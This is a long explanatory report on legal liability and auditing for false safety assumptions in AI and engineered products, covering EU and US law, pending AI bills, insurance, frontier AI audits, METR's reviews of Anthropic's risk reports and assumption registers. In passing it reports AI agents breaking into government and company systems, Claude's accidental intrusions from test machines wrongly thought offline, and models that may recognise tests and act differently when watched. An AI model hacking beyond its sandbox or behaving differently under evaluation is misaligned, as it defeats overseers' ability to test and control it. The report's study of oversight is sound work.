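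The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The date applies to each item separately, so two cars of the same design can fall under different laws if the maker sold one in November and the other in January. The directive also removes countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect. This matters for modelling errors because every car in a fleet can have the same error.

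A directive takes effect through national laws, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for passing them, too. In December 2025, the German government approved its bill, which would abolish Germany's €85 million liability cap. If a country misses the deadline, its courts cannot apply the directive directly against a private manufacturer. They must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as its wording allows, and an injured person may be able to sue the government for the delay.

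### When a product is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns the product, so it makes no difference how carefully the engineers worked. Courts consider the product's foreseeable use and misuse, how it may change if it keeps learning after sale, safety regulations, and any recall.

A pedestrian is entitled to expect a driverless car on a public road to cope with rain. The car in the braking example could not, and a valid proof about dry roads would not change that. A line in the manual advising owners to avoid wet roads would not help either, because a warning does not make a defective product safe. The maker would have a stronger defence if the car itself detected rain and slowed down.

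A single mistake by a trained model is weaker evidence of a defect, because a backup such as radar may make the car as a whole as safe as people can expect. But a wrong safety model may cast doubt on every product in the series. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that if pacemakers of one series had an abnormally high risk of failure, each could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. A claimant could similarly argue that every car whose maker relied on the 8 m/s² figure was defective.

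### How an injured person can prove it

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the evidence is usually in the company's files. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so the company could not simply hand over a million lines of test data.

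Courts must presume that the product was defective in three situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use.

In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely but would find excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says claimants need not explain how the AI system works. In the runway accident, the passengers could show that the network had marked a taxiway as the runway on a clear day, without showing which pictures were missing from the training data. The aircraft maker would then have to prove that something else caused the accident.

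These rules favour companies with good records. A maker with an assumption register can show which surfaces its brake tests covered, while one that has lost the test results will struggle to rebut a presumption. The directive does not define "likely", so how much the rules help claimants in practice will depend on what national courts accept.

### Updates and the state of knowledge

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It cannot use that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update still under its control. If a carmaker learns that the assumed braking figure is wrong and can change it over the internet, the carmaker will be liable for crashes that the update would have prevented. The claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable.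 The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product was sold, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

The *development-risk defence* protects a manufacturer that proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, either when the product was sold or at any time while the manufacturer controlled it. It does not matter what the company's own engineers knew or what their competitors usually checked. Knowledge counts only if it was accessible. In 1997 an adviser to the Court of Justice gave the example of a discovery that a researcher in Manchuria had published only in a local Chinese-language journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly have found.

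An English court interpreted the older version of this defence strictly in 2001. Blood services had known that some donated blood carried hepatitis C but could not tell which bags were infected. The judge held that the defence did not apply because the danger itself was known. On this reasoning, the defence would rarely cover a false assumption about a known hazard. Scientists know, for example, that snow affects camera images and that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks. The defence suits a factor nobody had thought of much better than a known one whose size or frequency had not been measured.

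Countries may exclude the defence under certain conditions, and Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products under the old law. Another defence applies when the law required the feature that made the product defective. Approval would not be enough. Carmakers could use this defence if a regulation required them to assume 8 m/s², but not if an authority merely accepted the figure.

### The AI Act and the abandoned liability directive

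The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives companies duties before anyone is hurt, but it does not entitle victims to compensation. The *provider*, usually the developer, of a high-risk system must manage foreseeable risks, check its data, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. It must also document the assumptions behind its main design choices and its data. Companies that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

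For many high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, providers assess their own compliance. Other systems need a notified body, like the one that certified the PIP implants. If that body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own, and it must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on its liability. Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main duties on high-risk systems:

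| Duties | Date |
|---|---|
| Notified bodies must be independent, competent and insured | 2 August 2025 |
| Providers of general-purpose models must document them, and assess severe risks from the most capable ones | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of systems for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, must meet the full requirements | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
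| The same requirements for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |

Cars and aircraft are largely outside these requirements. Instead, the EU will take the requirements into account when it writes the approval rules for each, as EASA is doing. The braking certificate therefore depends mainly on vehicle law. But if a company breaks a mandatory rule in either field, a court can presume that its product was defective, which makes it easier for a victim to claim.

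The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have helped people who had to prove fault, such as a company's careless use of an AI system. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that this carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal later that year. Claims against careless operators, and most claims by businesses, therefore still depend on each country's ordinary law.

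### How American courts judge a design

American product liability is mostly state law, and the states use different tests for a defective design. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the *risk-utility test*, the court weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. Many states require the claimant to identify a *reasonable alternative design*, a practical change that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. California allows claimants to use either test, depending on the case.

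An alternative design for the wet-road car is easy to describe. With a rain sensor and a limit of 60 km/h on wet roads, the car would have stopped within 30 metres. For a trained model, the claimant might have to show that different training data would have prevented the error without causing others, which could take months of expert work. Courts also have to decide whether an AI system is a product, which UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* calls a critical question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

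Negligence concerns the company's conduct. Judge Learned Hand proposed a famous rule in 1947, under which a party is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

B < P × L

Suppose wet-road testing would cost $2 million, and a wrong braking figure would cause $100 million of injuries across the fleet. If there was a 5% chance that the figure was wrong, the expected loss was $5 million, and skipping the tests was careless. If the chance was only 1%, it was $1 million, and a company could reasonably have skipped them. The verdict therefore depends on how doubtful the assumption seemed before the crash, and a company without an assumption register has no record of that. Courts rarely do this calculation with real figures, but juries weigh the same considerations.

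A product that breaks a safety rule is generally defective. Complying with the rules helps a manufacturer in court but does not usually protect it completely, because a compliant product may still be defective. Congress wrote this principle into the law on vehicle safety standards, which does not exempt compliant companies from common-law liability. Compliance carries more weight in Texas, where a product that meets a relevant mandatory federal standard is presumed not to be defective unless the claimant shows that the standard was inadequate or that the company withheld information from the regulator. The main exception to the general rule is preemption, which protects many makers of approved medical devices.

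### Federal bills on AI liability

Congress has not passed a general law on liability for AI. The most detailed bill is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) introduced in September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products. A *deployer*, the company or person that uses the system, would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

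Under the bill, a deployer could also be liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, so a developer could not use them to pass the cost of a false assumption to its customers. The law would apply to new lawsuits even over past harm, which Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* describes as a possible fairness and due process problem. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* records no progress beyond the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee.

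In autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into government and company systems, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that it would amend the main federal law against hacking. Operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew that their agents would recklessly cause damage. Developers would face the same liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. Nextgov's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill. A day later, LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (2026) still described it as planned.

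Anthropic's accidental intrusions show how the developer test might work. The company knew that Claude could hack, because it was testing that ability. A court would have to decide whether one unchecked layer of isolation was a reasonable safeguard. It would consider the false assumption only as part of deciding whether the company had been careless.

Senate negotiators were also discussing a broader duty of care. Under the version described in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws, and *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that federal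 courts would have a part in enforcement. A duty limited to known risks would not cover an assumption that nobody had questioned.

Two other drafts adopt ideas from product liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a March discussion draft that would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. In October, House Democrat Lori Trahan published draft legislation on harm caused by AI agents, according to Semafor's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the draft is meant to make it easier for victims to sue developers.

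Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, plan new legislation that may clarify when AI companies are liable (Ward, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*). Meanwhile, states are making their own rules, and 38 of them enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025 (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).

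### The braking certificate under both systems

Suppose the wet-road car hits a pedestrian, and investigators find a pre-sale test in the maker's files that showed only 5 m/s² in the rain. The maker is liable in both systems. In the United States, a jury may add punitive damages. The EU directive provides only for compensation, so any punishment depends on other laws.

If there was no such test but the maker could have run one, the result is the same under EU law, because anyone could have discovered how the brakes behave in rain. An American court hearing a negligence claim must decide whether a careful company would have run the test. A careful company would almost certainly have tested the brakes in ordinary rain, but skipping an expensive test on an unusual surface may have been reasonable.

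If, for example, a new additive in the road surface reacted with rain in a way no scientist had ever observed, the maker could not have known that its assumption was wrong. It would have the development-risk defence in most EU countries and would not be negligent in the United States. If someone later published the discovery and the maker could still update the car but did nothing, it would lose that defence for later crashes and would be negligent in the United States.

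| What the maker knew | Who pays under EU strict liability | Who pays under US negligence |
|---|---|---|
| It had a test that showed the figure was false | The maker | The maker, possibly with punitive damages |
| It could have found out with a cheap test | The maker | The maker |
| It could have found out, but only with a test too expensive for the apparent risk | The maker | The pedestrian or her insurer |
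| Nobody could have known | The pedestrian or her insurer, unless the country excludes the defence | The pedestrian or her insurer |

The table shows who bears the loss if the pedestrian has no claim against anyone else. In Europe, the car's compulsory insurance will often pay her first, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker. In the United States, a defective design claim might succeed in the third row even if a negligence claim fails, especially in a state that judges designs by consumer expectations.

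The systems differ only in the third row, but many of the hardest modelling errors fall in that row. They involve assumptions that experts accept, that usually hold, and that would be expensive to check.

### The argument for strict liability

The case for making companies pay for every harmful modelling error, including those in the third row, has four premises:

1. The maker chooses the safety model and decides what to leave out of it.
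2. The maker is best able to test whether the model fits the world.
3. The maker profits from selling a product that the model helped it to get approved.
4. Whoever chooses a risk, can best test it and profits from it should pay when it harms someone else.

The argument for strict liability is strong in the case of the braking car. The pedestrian did not choose the 8 m/s² figure, could not check it and earned nothing from it. Strict liability also means a court does not have to decide how doubtful the figure seemed years earlier. It will not make the maker run every test, since a company will not spend $2 million to save an expected $1 million. But it makes the company pay for the resulting harm, and it encourages cheaper precautions that a court might never hear about, such as driving more slowly in unfamiliar conditions.

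Some American lawyers favour a similar rule for AI. Law professor Paul Ohm told senators in September 2026 that Congress should adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In LaCasse's account, the proposal covers only serious injuries and deaths, and applies to deployers as well as developers. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger AI agents pose to others.

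The claim that one maker chooses the safety model is less convincing for *foundation models*, which are large trained models that other companies build into their own products. If a hospital software company uses one to summarise patient records, it and the model's supplier each choose part of what the safety argument assumes. The supplier chooses the training data and the general tests, and the software company decides that the model is suitable for medical records. The EU directive allows the patient to claim from both if a defective component made the product defective. The supplier has a defence if the fault came from the design of the finished product or the software company's instructions. This fits the premise well, provided the two companies recorded which assumptions each had made.

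Despite the maker's advantage in testing, an operator that disconnects the rain sensor and sends the car out in a storm knows more about the actual danger than the car's engineers, and should usually bear the loss. But if operators can easily ignore the approved conditions, the maker should have expected some of them to do so. Under the EU directive, the maker of a defective product must pay the victim in full even if someone else's conduct contributed, although it may recover a share from that person. The more easily the maker could have built the car to recognise that it was outside its approved conditions and stop, the less the operator's carelessness should excuse the maker.

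Profit is the weakest reason to single out the maker. The operator profits too, and passengers benefit from cheaper or safer transport. A developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from the product that causes harm, and may be unable to monitor or correct it. The maker's profit supports spreading the cost among those who benefit, which the maker can do by raising its prices, but it does not show that the maker should absorb the whole cost.

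Strict liability can fail even if all four premises are true, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $200 million a year to remove the danger, although society would gain if it did.

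Insurance might close part of that gap, but Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, doubt that it will (*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). They expect insurers to manage autonomous vehicle crashes fairly well, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to provide data. Many other AI incidents are rare, hidden or quickly out of date as evidence. Cyber insurers often assessed customers with questionnaires and set premiums mainly by revenue or industry, so better security did little to lower them. An AI disaster could also affect many customers at once if they all depended on the same model, and the insurer would then be unable to spread the loss.

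That evidence comes mostly from another kind of insurance, and insurers may learn to examine AI systems better. But they also price policies using a simplified model of the world, so they would face the same difficulty as everyone else. American nuclear law requires reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide about $16 billion for an accident. A similar fund could compensate more victims of AI, but for the largest disasters, rules that prevent the release of dangerous systems matter more than compensation afterwards.

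### Protecting companies that disclose and test their assumptions

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if the company meets stated requirements. For modelling errors, the rule could require the company to disclose the assumption, test it across the approved conditions and keep checking it after sale.

The best reason for a safe harbour is that liability can discourage people from recording safety information. An engineer's note that the braking figure is doubtful on polished roads is useful for safety, but a future claimant could also use it as evidence. Schwarcz and Wolff describe this problem in cyber insurance, where lawyers overseeing investigations sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place. A safe harbour would give companies a reason to keep honest assumption registers. It would also give small companies a clearer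 idea of how much testing is enough.

A bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis shows what such a rule might look like. According to PYMNTS, developers could claim immunity only if they published their main design specifications and a *model card*, a short description of a trained model and its limits. The immunity would cover only use by licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. This restriction is sensible because a doctor may be able to judge whether a tool suits a patient. But the patient, who has probably never read the model card, would bear the loss if both the developer and the doctor had acted reasonably.

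The most serious objection to a safe harbour is that full immunity would shift the loss from an honest error from the company that chose the assumption to the person it hit. Disclosing a car's braking assumption doesn't help a pedestrian, who has no way to refuse the risk. Someone would also have to decide whether the tests had been good enough, and companies would press for a standard they could pass. Schwarcz and Wolff fear a similar result from insurance, that companies will adopt symbolic safeguards that reduce their legal exposure without making anything safer. A fixed checklist could be worse than a general duty of care, because a company that had passed would have less reason to look for factors the list omitted.

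A narrower rule would avoid much of this. A company that had disclosed, tested and monitored an assumption would still have to compensate injured people, but it would be safe from punitive damages and from fines for the mistake itself. It would lose this protection once it had evidence that the assumption was false and failed to act. In the United States, the rule could save companies a lot of money, since punitive damages made up most of what the Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay. It would offer companies less in Europe, where punitive damages are rare. Companies there already have a reason to keep good records, because a court can presume a defect when a company withholds them.

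## What an AI safety audit should check, and who should answer for it

Good records may protect a company in court, but they improve safety only when someone checks them against the real world. An auditor could do this, but many audits check only whether the company followed its own procedure or whether its conclusion follows from its assumptions. The braking certificate would pass both checks even though the car would still hit the obstacle.

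### Procedure, argument and assumptions

An audit of procedure requires little more than records. The Special Committee that reviewed the 737 MAX did this kind of audit when it found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process. An audit of the argument requires the safety case and someone able to follow it. An audit of the assumptions requires someone to measure the brakes, calculate the volatility or try the network connection, which takes access and sometimes months of experiments.

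An auditor can agree with a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. If METR had reported only that it agreed, readers would have trusted the survey more than they should have.

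An assumption can also fail while the written procedure looks sound. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months in contractors' conversations with its models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic then downgraded its verdict from February. An auditor who read only the company's policies could easily have missed the gap, but sending a few forbidden requests through the contractors' system would probably have revealed it in an afternoon.

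### The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts verify what the leading AI developers say about safety and security, and also judge their practices. The auditors would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including systems that only its staff use. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

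| Level | What the auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Match the best current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | Recommended now for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer things for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
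| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors would need access to the trained model's internals, the training process, governance records, staff, and figures on how the company divides its computing power. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

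Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research. These co-authors know the practical obstacles, but their employers could also gain from more demand for audits.

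Under the proposal's rules on how long a finding lasts, each finding should state its assumptions and the conditions under which it holds, and should lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Auditors should also choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and check that a test measures what it is supposed to and resembles real use.

The levels mostly describe how far an auditor has to trust the company, so they help against deception but much less against honest error. Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that their test machines were offline, and even an auditor who could detect every lie would have heard the same wrong answer from both. An audit report should therefore state both its level and which important assumptions the auditors tested themselves.

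### What the rules required in December 2026

The newest US commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* adds that the accord calls for four layers of controls and leaves room for federal legislation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

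Two states and the European Union have rules of their own:

| Rule | Outside check | What it says about assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Companies hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Depends on minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (in force since January 2026) | Developers must describe their use of outside assessors but need not use any | Requires no list of assumptions, but prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and in good faith |
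| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect on 1 January 2027) | None required | Requires no list, but developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Independent evaluators test the most capable models, with some exceptions | Developers must state when their justification would stop holding, and update their report if that happens |

Under the accord's timetable, the companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due in January. Internal controls are mostly procedures, such as who must approve a release. If the standards cover only these procedures, an auditor could confirm that every control had worked without checking whether the tests used to justify the approval resembled real use.

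The state laws mainly give the public more information. Incident reports may reveal a false assumption, but only after something has gone wrong. METR's guide for AI companies' staff summarises Illinois's measure, SB 315, alongside the other two states' laws and the EU code.

The EU code comes closest to an assumption register. Suppose a developer writes that its justification depends on attackers being unable to remove the model's safeguards cheaply. If someone publishes a cheap method, the developer has to revisit the justification and tell the EU's AI Office. But the code doesn't require a named person to watch for such a method, and a developer can still leave out a condition it never thought of. Companies that haven't signed the code must show some other way that they meet the AI Act's duties.

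Voluntary standards can still matter in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo the tug lost. An AI developer that skips a cheap test could likewise be careless even if all its rivals skip it. A standard that recommends the test would help a claimant show that the test was reasonable.

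### METR and the factor of two

In November 2026, METR published an unusually well-informed challenge to a developer's estimate. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated the company's progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

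In its public August report, Anthropic described the boost AI gave its research as significant but less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it acknowledged that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

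In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The disagreement was mainly about uncertainty rather than arithmetic. A figure of 1.97 is below the threshold of two, but when the uncertainty is much larger than 0.03, the figure is almost no help in determining which side of the threshold the company is on.

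METR had far more access for this review than for its October review of another part of the same report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

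METR's own estimate shows how much a number can depend on its assumptions. It used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Choice | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Main analysis, with uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other choices, for instance about how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
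| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Treating the 1.5-to-2.8 range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives a chance of between a third and a little over a half that the true figure exceeds two. This calculation leaves out the additional uncertainty from the other rows. METR also considered evidence besides the benchmarks and concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

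News reports dropped some of these limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and its summary did not limit this claim to well-specified tasks.

Readers cannot check the conclusion themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

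In early November, Anthropic said in a document for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's review may have contributed to this change, but Anthropic was already moving toward that view. Without METR, the public would have known only that the August figure was below two.

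### How banks divide the work

American bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem for years, because a bank can lose a lot of money by relying on a wrong financial model. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another supervisor issued guidance that distinguished three roles. The business unit that owned a model was accountable for its use. The validators were people who had not built the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Internal auditors checked whether the owners and validators were doing their jobs.

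The supervisors replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what they withdrew, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for clear roles and for *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. But under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends more on how rigorous the review is than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing.

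AI developers could still borrow the division of work, which would look like this for the braking car:

| Role | Task | What this person or team should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Chooses the braking figure and keeps it up to date | Whether the figure is true in the approved conditions |
| Validator | Repeats important tests and tries conditions the owner left out | Whether the evidence supports the figure |
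| Internal auditor | Checks that the validator was free to object and that someone acted on the objections | Whether the company's checks work |
| Outside auditor | Tests a selection of assumptions and reports to people outside the company | Whether the published findings are accurate within their stated limits |

Two parts of the bank guidance deal directly with modelling errors. *Outcomes analysis* compares a model's output with what happened, and could have shown S&P that volatility was nearly double its figure. Under the guidance, banks should also look for assumptions that several models share. For a developer of advanced AI, one such assumption is that its models behave the same in tests as in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, every claim that depends on those tests is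 weaker.

Some developers already have something like a validator. Anthropic's stress-testing team drafted a review, which the company shared with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The August 2026 report also contains a review by Claude. Claude may find mistakes that people miss, but it falls short of effective challenge on independence, because it is reviewing an argument about Anthropic's own models, and on influence, because it cannot make the company change anything.

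### An assumption register, field by field

An assumption register gives these people something specific to check. The braking proof assumes both that the brakes act at once and that they slow the car at 8 m/s², so it needs two entries. The entry for the second might look like this, with invented test details:

| Field | What it should contain | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent claim | Every conclusion that needs the assumption | The car stops within 30 metres from 20 m/s |
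| Named owner | One person with the authority to order tests and restrict the product | The head of vehicle dynamics, by name |
| Evidence | Who tested what, where and when | 400 full-force stops on two dry tracks in March 2026, and none in rain |
| Valid range | The conditions the evidence covers | Dry, level asphalt and at least 3 mm of tread |
| Effect if false | What happens, and how wrong the figure can be before it happens | Below 6.7 m/s², the car cannot stop in time, and at 5 m/s² it hits the obstacle at 36 km/h |
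| Warning sign in service | A measurement that would reveal the problem early | Rain, wheel slip, or any full-force stop below 7.2 m/s² |
| Action when it appears | What happens, who does it and how soon | The car limits itself to 60 km/h at once, and the owner reviews the figure within two days |

The entry makes the missing rain tests obvious. If the certificate covers all weather, even an auditor who knows nothing about brakes can see that the approved conditions go beyond the valid range. The action is also limited, because a car travelling at 60 km/h can stop within 30 metres only if it slows at about 4.6 m/s² or more. It can't do that on ice, so ice needs a separate response.

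The owner also needs to know how quickly a warning sign would appear. If one full-force stop in ten falls below 7.2 m/s², 29 stops give a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does. If only one in a hundred does, the same chance requires 299 stops. A fleet that makes one full-force stop every 50,000 kilometres would have to drive about 15 million kilometres to make that many, so scheduled brake tests would be better than waiting. The safety performance indicators in UL 4600 are warning signs of this kind.

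AI companies have used simpler versions of such a register. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered before releasing GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Anthropic presented its August 2026 argument about misaligned models as numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient". A register would require someone to sign that claim and state what evidence would show it to be false.

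### Three false assumptions, tried against the register

Boeing's entry would have recorded that the "major" rating of an MCAS malfunction, and so the use of a single sensor, depended on pilots responding promptly. As evidence, it would have listed the FAA's guidance and simulator sessions in which no other alarms went off. An accurate valid range would have excluded the most likely cause of a malfunction, a false sensor reading, because a false reading sets off several alarms. The entry's owner would have had to review it when Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016.

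But Boeing could have written "FAA guidance" as its evidence and "all trained crews" as the range, and many reviewers would have accepted both. The register would have worked only if the FAA had read it and required tests with the alarms that a real failure would cause.

The warning sign might have been more useful than the original entry. Boeing's rating implied that at most one crew in 10,000 would fail to recover. By the end of October 2018, two crews were known to have faced the malfunction, and one had crashed. If the assumption had been true, the chance of at least one failure in two cases would have been about one in 5,000. Other crews may have recovered without reporting the malfunction, but the crash would have been unsurprising only if there had been thousands of them. A register that required Boeing to ground the aircraft at that point could have prevented the second accident,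 more than four months later.

S&P's volatility figure is the easiest of the three to catch. The evidence field would have contained messages from a bank that wanted a high rating, and a validator could have calculated the real figure from market prices. The effect-if-false field would have shown that the notes could not earn AAA at 25%. S&P had already decided on 25% when it issued the rating on 31 October 2006, so the register would not have stopped it. But the register would have left a dated record of what S&P knew, which makes such a decision riskier for the people who make it.

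In its security tests, Anthropic had already put the assumption of isolation in writing by telling Claude that it had no internet access. Anyone compiling a register could have made an entry for each factual statement in the test instructions and asked for the evidence. A blank field for the last connection test would have been easy to notice. To fill in the effect-if-false field, they would also have had to ask what Claude would do on a real network. But the register could still have failed if Anthropic and Irregular had each named the other as the owner.

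### Paperwork and missing entries

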